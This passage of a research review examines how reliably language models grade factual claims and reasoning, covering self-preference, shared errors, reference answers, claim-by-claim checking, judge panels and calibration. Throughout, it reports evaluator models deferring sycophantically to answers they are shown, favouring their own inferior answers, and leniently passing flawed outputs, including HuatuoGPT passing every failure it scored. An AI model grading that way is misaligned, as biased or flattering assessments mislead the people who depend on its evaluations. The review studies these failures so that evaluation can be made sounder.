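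The next table shows acceptance rates, calculated from the published counts, for other models' answers to questions the evaluator had answered correctly. The last column instead covers questions the evaluator had got wrong.

| Evaluator | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted where the evaluator had been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 86% | 68% | 73% |
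| GPT-4 Turbo | 79% | 20% | 78% |
| PaLM-2 | 91% | 84% | 89% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo accepted 68% of the wrong answers here even though it had answered the same questions correctly, so shared error can't explain the result. It either didn't use its knowledge or deferred to the answer it was given. Oh and colleagues raise the possibility of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with whatever the model is shown.

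GPT-4 Turbo accepted 35 of 45 right answers to questions it had got wrong itself, about the same rate as on questions it had got right. If it had only compared each answer with its own, it would have rejected those 35. Since it was strict with wrong answers, it may have recognised some right answers that it had failed to recall. A learned mistake may therefore be less fixed than the formula with s assumes, at least when the evaluator is shown the right answer, which doesn't happen when a model grades its own wrong answer.

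### Planted errors in newer models

Mancoridis and Hitzig tested whether newer models recognise their own bad explanations. In one of their twelve tests, a model had to answer a question correctly but give a wrong explanation as if it were right. Their example is that 2 + 2 is 4 because adding two and two gives five. In a separate call, the same model then judged whether the answer was right but the reasoning incorrect or misleading.

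On the agreement scale, 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ten models averaged 0.58, which on a yes/no question means that they flagged about 79% of the planted errors. GPT-4o scored 1.00, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.90, and GPT-5 scored −0.05, which means that GPT-5 flagged slightly less than half of the errors.

When a model misses an error it has just planted, this isn't shared error in the usual sense, because the model hasn't learned the error as a fact. GPT-5 may have overlooked its errors, or its explanations may not really have been wrong, in which case it was right not to flag them. The score doesn't show which happened, because it compares the model only with itself. A high score is also ambiguous, because "yes" is the expected reply both in this test and in a companion test with correct explanations. A model that always replied "yes" would get a perfect score on both.

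The models did worst when the planted fault was a gap in the explanation. One example picks 11 as the prime number in a list because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3, without mentioning other divisors. Agreement on this test averaged −0.08, about chance level.

A model that agrees with itself is not necessarily more reliable. Mancoridis and Hitzig compared self-consistency across all twelve tests with how often the models repeated medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. After adjusting for accuracy on medical exam questions, they found that the more consistent models repeated more of these mistakes. This could be because a model that applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks will agree with itself.

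The evidence for that explanation is weak, however. The pattern comes from comparing at most ten models, and a model's consistency on a medical concept didn't predict how often it made mistakes on that concept. The link also weakened substantially when the researchers left out the test with incomplete explanations. In that test, consistent models are the ones that flag gaps in their own explanations, and shared error gives no reason to expect those models to make more medical mistakes.

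### Isolating self-preference

A model may give its own passages high scores because it is biased towards them, because it is lenient with every generator, or because its passages are better. A crossed design, in which every evaluator rates every generator's passages on the same questions, separates these explanations. Here are invented mean scores that three evaluators, models A, B and C, give to passages generated by A and B.

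| Evaluator | A's passages | B's passages |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 4.4 |
| B | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 4.3 | 4.1 |

A gives its own passages 4.8, while B and C give them 4.4 on average. This gap of 0.4 overstates A's self-preference, because A also gives B's passages a higher score than C does. A better estimate is

self-preference of A = (A's score for A − A's score for B) − (C's score for A − C's score for B)

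The first bracket removes A's general leniency, which raises both of A's scores equally. The second removes the difference in quality between the two sets of passages, as judged by C, which wrote neither. The result is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, half of the raw gap. B gives both sets the same score, but the same calculation also gives 0.2 for B because C rates B's passages lower than A's.

The tester can use expert human scores in place of C, or hold quality fixed by comparing only passages that are equally good. But neither method removes the effect of mistakes that A makes both as writer and as grader. If A has learned a false fact that the other evaluators haven't, it will overrate the passages in which it stated that fact, and the tester will count this as self-preference. The tester can avoid this by comparing A's wrong passages with other models' passages that make the same mistake.

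### A medical model's scores for itself

*CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured self-preference with the raw gap. GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a medical model, diagnosed 40 rare cases, each in five versions with progressively fewer clues. Those two models and two others then scored the outputs with access to the correct diagnosis, using a seven-part rubric that runs from 0 to 1. A panel of two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs with the same rubric.

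| Generator | Its own score | Other evaluators' average | Gap | Human panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1-8B | 0.882 | 0.786 | 0.096 | 0.699 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.051 | 0.867 |

Ajmal and colleagues describe HuatuoGPT's gap as severe bias, but general leniency may explain much of it. In another part of the study, the evaluators scored outputs that the panel had marked as failures. HuatuoGPT passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score, while GPT-4o-mini passed 68 of 142. HuatuoGPT would show no self-preference by the crossed calculation if it also scored GPT-4o-mini's outputs about 0.1 higher than the other evaluators did.

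The human scores suggest that the other evaluators were also lenient with HuatuoGPT's outputs. If all the averages cover the same outputs, those evaluators scored them 0.087 higher than the panel did. That gap is nearly as large as the one between HuatuoGPT's own score and theirs, so their average may not reflect the outputs' true quality.

Neither the rubric nor the correct diagnosis prevented high scores for bad reasoning. GPT-4o-mini passed only 15.5% of the failures on the accuracy of the diagnosis, but passed 97.0% of them on how well they weighed alternative diagnoses. Having the correct diagnosis helped it spot a wrong one, but did little to help it judge the argument.

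### Does a model favour text because it wrote it?

One proposed cause of self-preference is self-recognition, a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported in 2024 that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated in models that judged news summaries, but a correlation doesn't prove that one causes the other. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, point out that early tests could also count a model as biased for preferring its own text when that text was better.

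Several research groups tried to solve this problem in 2025. Some used maths, coding and exam questions with known answers, and others used neutral models as referees. This let them look only at comparisons in which the judge's own answer was worse than the other one.

An average over all comparisons can hide a judge's bias toward its own answers. Suppose a judge's own answer is better in 80% of comparisons. If it picks its own answer in 90% of those and in 40% of the rest, it picks its own answer 80% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4). This matches how often its answer is better, even though the judge wrongly prefers its own answer in 40% of the comparisons where that answer is worse.

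Even a vote for the judge's own wrong answer may not be caused by self-preference. The judge has already failed to answer the question, so it may also be unable to judge it and may vote almost at random. Roytburg and colleagues control for this by keeping the question and changing the author:

1. They find a question on which the judge gave a wrong answer and a rival gave a right one, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own.
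2. They replace the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and record the probability that the judge votes for that.
3. They subtract the second probability from the first.

If a judge votes for its own wrong answer with 50% probability and for the other model's wrong answer with 45% probability, only the 5-point difference can be self-preference. For tasks without a single right answer, such as summaries, "better" and "worse" replace "right" and "wrong".

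Roytburg and colleagues repeated four earlier sets of experiments with this control, using 16 models and 37,448 evaluation pairs. Only 10.4% of the measured bias exceeded the control. In half of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was not statistically significant. The results varied widely, as this selection shows.

| Judge | Task | Probability of voting for its own worse answer | Excess over the control, in points |
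|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 62.0% | 19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 53.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Exam questions (MMLU) | 35.5% | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 37.6% | 9.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Competition maths | 28.3% | −2.1 |
| GPT-4 | News summaries (XSum) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

GPT-4 voted for its own inferior summaries less often than for other models' inferior ones, which contradicts the earlier finding on news summaries. But GPT-5, rather than human readers, provided the labels for that task, so errors in its judgement could have affected the result.

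Self-preference may matter more in some settings than the 10.4% suggests. On the MMLU exam questions, which cover many academic subjects, the excess was statistically significant for seven of eleven judges and tended to be larger for bigger models. These questions are closer to a science fact-check than news summaries or competition maths are. The two largest excesses in the table come from only 58 and 50 questions, though, so their exact sizes are uncertain.

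Some of the remaining bias could come from errors the judge shares with its own answers. A judge that has learned a false fact may prefer its own wrong answer to another model's different wrong answer because its own matches the false fact. Roytburg and colleagues checked this by limiting the control to models that had given the same wrong answer as the judge. The results were less precise but consistent with the main ones, so shared errors probably don't explain all of the remaining bias.

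A model may also favour its own answers because it prefers their style, without recognising that it wrote them. Roytburg and colleagues suggest that training may give a model both a way of writing and a preference for text written that way. Having the judges reason before they voted didn't reliably reduce self-preference, and increased it in some of the Qwen models.

These tests all involved choosing between two answers, so the 10.4% can't be used to correct a rating such as the 0.882 that HuatuoGPT gave itself. A pass/fail or 1-to-5 rating would need its own control, in which the model rates passages from other generators that contain the same errors.

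### GPT-4 Turbo's scores in the science experiment

GPT-4 Turbo rated only its own passages in Bajpai and colleagues' experiment, so general leniency, shared error and self-preference could each explain its high scores for wrong ones. The three explanations differ in what they predict about its ratings of another generator's wrong passages:

| Explanation | Other model's passage with the same false statement | Other model's passage with a different false statement |
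|---|---|---|
| General leniency | High score | High score |
| Shared error | High score | Low score |
| Self-preference | Low score | Low score |

Having GPT-4 Turbo rate the other two generators' passages would have completed most of the crossed design with about 1,500 more ratings. Those ratings could have shown whether GPT-4 Turbo favoured its own passages. To tell whether shared error was the cause, someone would also have had to mark the false statements in the wrong passages, because two models can give the same wrong answer for different reasons.

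Other experiments offer some indirect evidence on the three explanations. In Oh and colleagues' trivia test, GPT-4 Turbo accepted only 20% of other models' wrong answers to questions it had answered correctly, so it wasn't lenient in every setting. But those answers were mostly short, and Tu and colleagues found that a long reasoning passage can make an evaluator much more accepting. The 20% figure also covers only questions GPT-4 Turbo had answered correctly, and Thakur and colleagues estimated that it usually accepted an answer when it was unsure.

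Shared error probably contributed, since GPT-4 Turbo seems to have repeated many of its mistakes across attempts. Self-preference is harder to estimate. Roytburg and colleagues found none in GPT-4's judgements of news summaries but found it in several large models on exam questions.

Self-preference can't be the main reason GPT-3.5 Turbo gave high scores, because it gave them just as readily to wrong passages by the other two generators.

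## What makes a fact-check rating more reliable?

Giving the evaluator a correct reference answer is the best-supported way to make a fact-check rating more reliable. Checking each claim against search results and scoring the logic separately can catch errors that a single overall rating misses, but both raise false alarms. Adding evaluators helps less than one might expect from their number. Testers can learn how well any design works only by trying it on passages of known quality.

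### Reference answers

In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) tested how much a reference helps an evaluator decide whether a response is correct. They collected 1,200 responses from six models to 200 questions. Experts wrote 160 of the questions for the study, all on business and finance. The other 40 were maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench, a popular test of chatbots. Three analysts judged each response and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers dropped the roughly 13% of responses on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

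Five of the six models then judged the responses with no reference, with an answer they had written themselves, or with one that a person had written or corrected. Since these models had also answered the questions, Krumdick and colleagues could compare each model's judgements on questions it had got right with those on questions it had got wrong. The table shows the models' agreement with the analysts, measured by Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Each cell gives kappa without a reference, then with the human reference.

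| Evaluator | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.21 → 0.67 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.62 → 0.74 | 0.21 → 0.72 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.07 → 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.13 → 0.55 |
| Yi-1.5-34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.26 → 0.59 |

Without a reference, four of the five evaluators agreed much less with the analysts on questions the evaluators had themselves got wrong. Kappa tends to fall anyway when most responses are wrong, as they may be on hard questions. But with the human reference, kappa rose to between 0.55 and 0.72 on those same questions, so the mix of responses can't be the main cause of the low agreement.

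An evaluator's own answer was a poor substitute for a human reference. When GPT-4o chose the better of two responses using its own answer as the reference, its kappa was 0.78 on questions it had answered correctly and 0.14 on those it had answered incorrectly. With a human reference, its kappa on the questions it had answered incorrectly was 0.80.

Krumdick and colleagues also report that a small evaluator with a good reference can beat a large one without one. When judging single responses, Qwen2.5-7B with human references had a kappa of 0.63, against 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own references. But GPT-4o did better at choosing between two responses, with 0.64 against 0.56.

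A wrong reference is worse than none. The researchers edited the human references so that they kept their style but reached a wrong answer, and compared the effects on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly:

| Reference | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Written or corrected by a person | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o and verified by people | 0.61 |
| Taken from a different question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
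| Edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

Evaluators rejected many correct responses when given the wrong references. The difference between human references and verified GPT-4o references was not statistically significant, so a tester may be able to save work by checking model answers instead of writing new ones. The checking is essential because GPT-4 wrote MT-Bench's original references, and 15 of the 40 that Krumdick and colleagues examined were wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 when it was 3.

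References also take a long time to write. Each business and finance question took about an hour to create, including an answer with full reasoning. An answer of only "yes" or "no" would be quicker to write, but it would give the evaluator little help with the individual statements in a passage.

An evaluator may also ignore its reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked evaluators to grade answers against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy in grading against the given reference fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Evaluators often rejected answers that matched the wrong reference.

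This matters less for fact-checking than it seems, because a user would want the evaluator to resist a false reference. The more relevant case is a true reference that contradicts something false the evaluator has learned. Lee and colleagues tested this with trivia questions that the evaluators had answered wrongly. The evaluators were almost equally accurate whether the reference was true or repeated their own mistake, so they seem to have accepted the correction. *Task Matters* (2025) warns that stronger models may be more biased towards their own knowledge, but its evidence is GPT-5.2's results on other tasks.

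### Checking one claim at a time

When no reference exists, a system can split the passage into single claims, search for evidence on each, and label each as supported or not. If a passage said "Tanganyika is longer than Baikal, and at 1,700 metres it is also deeper," the system would separately check whether Tanganyika is longer, whether it is 1,700 metres deep, and whether it is deeper than Baikal. A search would return the true depth of 1,470 metres, even if the evaluator had learned the wrong figure.

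FActScore (2023) popularised this approach, but *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) notes that FActScore's method of extracting claims was specific to biographies. SAFE (2024) runs up to five rounds of Google searches for each fact before a model gives a verdict, according to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026). VeriScore (2024) skips opinions and other unverifiable statements, and uses the surrounding sentences to interpret each claim.

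Later systems are mainly designed to check claims more efficiently. According to *ElementCheck* (2026), VeriFastScore uses a small trained model to extract and verify all claims in roughly one pass, after the evidence has been collected. FaStFact skips the search for claims it can already judge confidently. It also reads longer documents, because search snippets often leave out necessary evidence.

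Splitting a text into claims seems fairly reliable. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand. One claim misstated the original text, 13 made no sense without their context, and the system had missed three claims. A claim such as "it is also deeper" is useless to a search engine unless the system replaces "it" with the name of the lake it refers to. *DecMetrics* (2025) cites evidence that the final verdicts depend on how a system splits the text, so two systems may score the same passage differently. One possible remedy, described in *The Warrant Gap* (2026), is to check each claim again with the full original statement in view.

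*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) applied claim checking to reasoning. Its system, ReasonDiag, treats each sentence as a step and skips those with nothing to check, such as "Let us consider this approach". It identifies which earlier steps each remaining step depends on, checks factual claims through web searches, and separately checks whether each step follows from them.

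On 13 long reasoning passages in which people had labelled 1,171 checkable sentences, ReasonDiag found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. GPT-5, prompted to give a yes/no verdict on each sentence, found 66% of the errors, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were wrong. For every 100 real errors, these figures imply about 182 false alarms from ReasonDiag and 87 from GPT-5.

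ReasonDiag therefore catches more errors partly because it is stricter. It flags a claim if the search finds no evidence or conflicting evidence. The researchers chose this rule because a person would review the flags. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers and noted that researchers generally intend automated fact-checkers to support human decisions, not replace them. A fact-check rating used without human review would need a lower rate of false alarms.

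### Averages and weakest links

The tester also has to combine the verdicts on single claims into a score for the passage. The score can be the share of claims that the evidence supports, or the tester can use a weakest-link rule, which fails the passage if any claim fails. *DeepFact* (2026) uses such a rule to turn the verdicts of several claim checkers into verdicts on whole sentences.

Suppose a passage comparing the depths of Lake Baikal and Lake Tanganyika contains ten claims. The decisive error in the table is a depth of 1,700 metres for Tanganyika, which makes it deeper than Baikal. The harmless slip is a depth of 1,200 metres for Tanganyika, which leaves Baikal deeper.

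| Claims in the passage | Average | Weakest link | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten true | 100% | Pass | Right |
| Nine true, one decisive error | 90% | Fail | Wrong |
| Nine true, one harmless slip | 90% | Fail | Right |
| Nineteen true, one decisive error | 95% | Fail | Wrong |

On a scale from 1 to 5, an average of 90% becomes 4.6, which rounds to 5. The average hides the decisive error because it weights the lake's depth the same as every other claim. A generator can also raise its score by adding true but irrelevant statements, as the last row shows. The weakest-link rule avoids both problems but rejects the passage with the harmless slip.

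A weakest-link rule also compounds the checker's mistakes. If a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, and these mistakes are independent, a passage of ten true claims has a 60% chance of passing (0.95<sup>10</sup>). With 90 claims, about the average number of checkable sentences in Chen and colleagues' passages, the chance is 1%.

A better rule might be to correct each false claim and check whether the conclusion still follows. Changing 1,700 metres to 1,470 reverses the conclusion, but changing 1,200 to 1,470 does not. The evaluator would need to know the right correction and which claims the answer depends on. ReasonDiag tries to record those dependencies.

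### A separate check of the logic

Checking each claim separately can lose the connection between claims. "Tanganyika is longer than Baikal" passes on its own, but splitting the passage removes the word "so" that links it to a conclusion about depth. A separate logic check keeps that link. It takes the facts as given and tests only whether each step follows, as the annotators of Jacovi and colleagues' dataset did.

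ReasonDiag has a language model translate each step into formulas, then uses a program called Z3 to test whether the conclusion follows. Any unstated assumption counts as an error. The sentence "Baikal is in Siberia, so it freezes in winter" would fail unless the passage also stated that Siberian lakes freeze. Ordinary explanations leave many such assumptions unstated, so this check will probably reject many reasonable arguments.

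The method works much better when every premise is explicit. *LogicGraph* (Wu, Zhang et al., 2026) tested a similar check on artificial logic problems. The check agreed with human experts on 98.8% of steps and 95.2% of whole proofs. Three language models acting as evaluators agreed with the experts on 77% to 87% of steps and 71% to 84% of proofs, even with reference solutions. But the researchers had generated the problems from formal rules, which made them unusually easy to translate back into formulas.

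For science explanations, a second prompt to check the logic is probably more practical than a formal proof. With this prompt, the evaluator would assume that every supporting statement is true and rate from 1 to 5 how well they support the conclusion. The lower of the factual and logic ratings can then serve as the overall score. A passage with a 5 for facts and a 1 for logic would get a 1, instead of the 3 it would get from an average. A logic check may add little on trivia, since few passages in Jacovi and colleagues' dataset had a bad inference as their only fault.

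### Other evaluators and panels

Using a different model as the evaluator removes self-preference, but the two models may still share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that evaluators overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own. The effect was strongest for models from the evaluator's own company.

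A panel of several evaluators can outvote one member's mistake only if the others don't make it too. If k evaluators' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel provides about as much information as this number of independent evaluators:

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, which is close to a logic check. On the main dataset, the correlation between models was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent evaluators of the same accuracy would almost never have been wrong together. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time.

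| Dataset | Panel | Best single model |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel did no better than its best member, but to use that member alone, a user has to know which one it is. On MNLI, the panel scored above the models' average of 67.5%, so using it was better than picking a model at random. The test may also exaggerate the models' shared errors, since some sentences were chosen because people disagree on them, and a model was counted as wrong whenever its answer differed from that of the majority of 100 people.

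Newer models still seem to share errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy when choosing between two responses, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, making the three equivalent to only 1.4 independent evaluators. Leading models from different companies shared errors about as much as three Gemini models did, so choosing models from different companies doesn't necessarily make their ratings more independent.

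Adding five small open models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of independent evaluators from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel was ahead by 71.3% to 68.0%. Adding more independent evaluators therefore helps only if they are accurate enough.

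More elaborate voting may not help either. Kohli found that established ways of weighting the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, neither of two rules designed to account for shared errors beat a simple majority vote on any of eight factuality datasets.

### Calibration

Calibrating a fact-check rating means running it on passages of known quality and using the results to interpret later scores. This shows which cut-off to use and whether the rating is worth using, but it doesn't make the evaluator better at finding errors.

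The best cut-off depends on the share of passages that are right and on how harmful each kind of mistake is. Suppose the invented evaluator rates 1,000 passages, of which 900 are right. Raising the cut-off from 4 to 5 lowers its acceptance rate by 20 points for wrong passages and 15 points for right ones, so it rejects 20 more wrong passages but also 135 more right ones. The change is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong passage is at least 6.75 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. If only 500 passages are right, the change rejects 100 more wrong passages and 75 more right ones.

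If a tester knows how often the evaluator accepts correct and incorrect passages, they can also estimate the share of a generator's passages that are correct from the share the evaluator accepts. This correction is of little use when J is low, because a small error in the accepted share then changes the estimate a lot. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a more careful version that includes both error rates in the estimate and can allow them to differ between groups of passages.

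The correction fails if the acceptance rates change. An evaluator may be much more lenient with one generator than with another, so *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* recommends calibrating each pair of models separately. The labels also have to be right. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses labelled claims to set a cut-off score, then removes claims in new text that score below it. A language model labelled those claims using a reference answer, so any labelling mistakes would affect the cut-off.

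### A protocol for testing a 1-to-5 rating

The following test separates an evaluator's failure to recognise false statements from the limits of judging reasoning by its facts.

1. Fix the evaluator, the prompt and the method of turning replies into scores. Decide whether the rating is meant to measure factual accuracy, logical validity or answer correctness.
2. Collect passages from the generators that the rating will be used on, with similar questions. With 100 right and 100 wrong passages, a J of 0.15 has a margin of error of about 0.12. With 400 of each, the margin falls to about 0.06.
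3. Have two experts label the content independently, without seeing the scores. They should mark each claim as true, false or uncheckable, and each step as valid or invalid. They should also record whether the final answer is right and whether each error changes it. A third expert can settle disagreements. Krumdick and colleagues let their analysts use outside sources but not chatbots, which keeps the models' mistakes out of the labels.
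4. Check that the sample includes true statements with a bad inference, and right answers with a false statement. If these are rare, edit some sound passages to create them, and report the edited passages separately because planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones.
5. Run the evaluator on every passage, then repeat the test with a reworded prompt. Also have it judge the answers with and without the reasoning, to find out whether the reasoning misleads it.
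6. Split the questions into two halves. Choose the cut-off on one half, and report the AUROC and both acceptance rates on the other, with their margins of error. Using the same passages for both would make the rating look better than it is.
7. Calculate the AUROC separately for each property that the experts labelled. A high AUROC for facts and a low one for answers would mean that the evaluator recognises false statements but that these don't predict wrong answers well. A low AUROC for facts would mean that the evaluator can't do the basic task.
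8. Compare the results across generators and subjects, and repeat the test whenever the evaluator or a generator changes.
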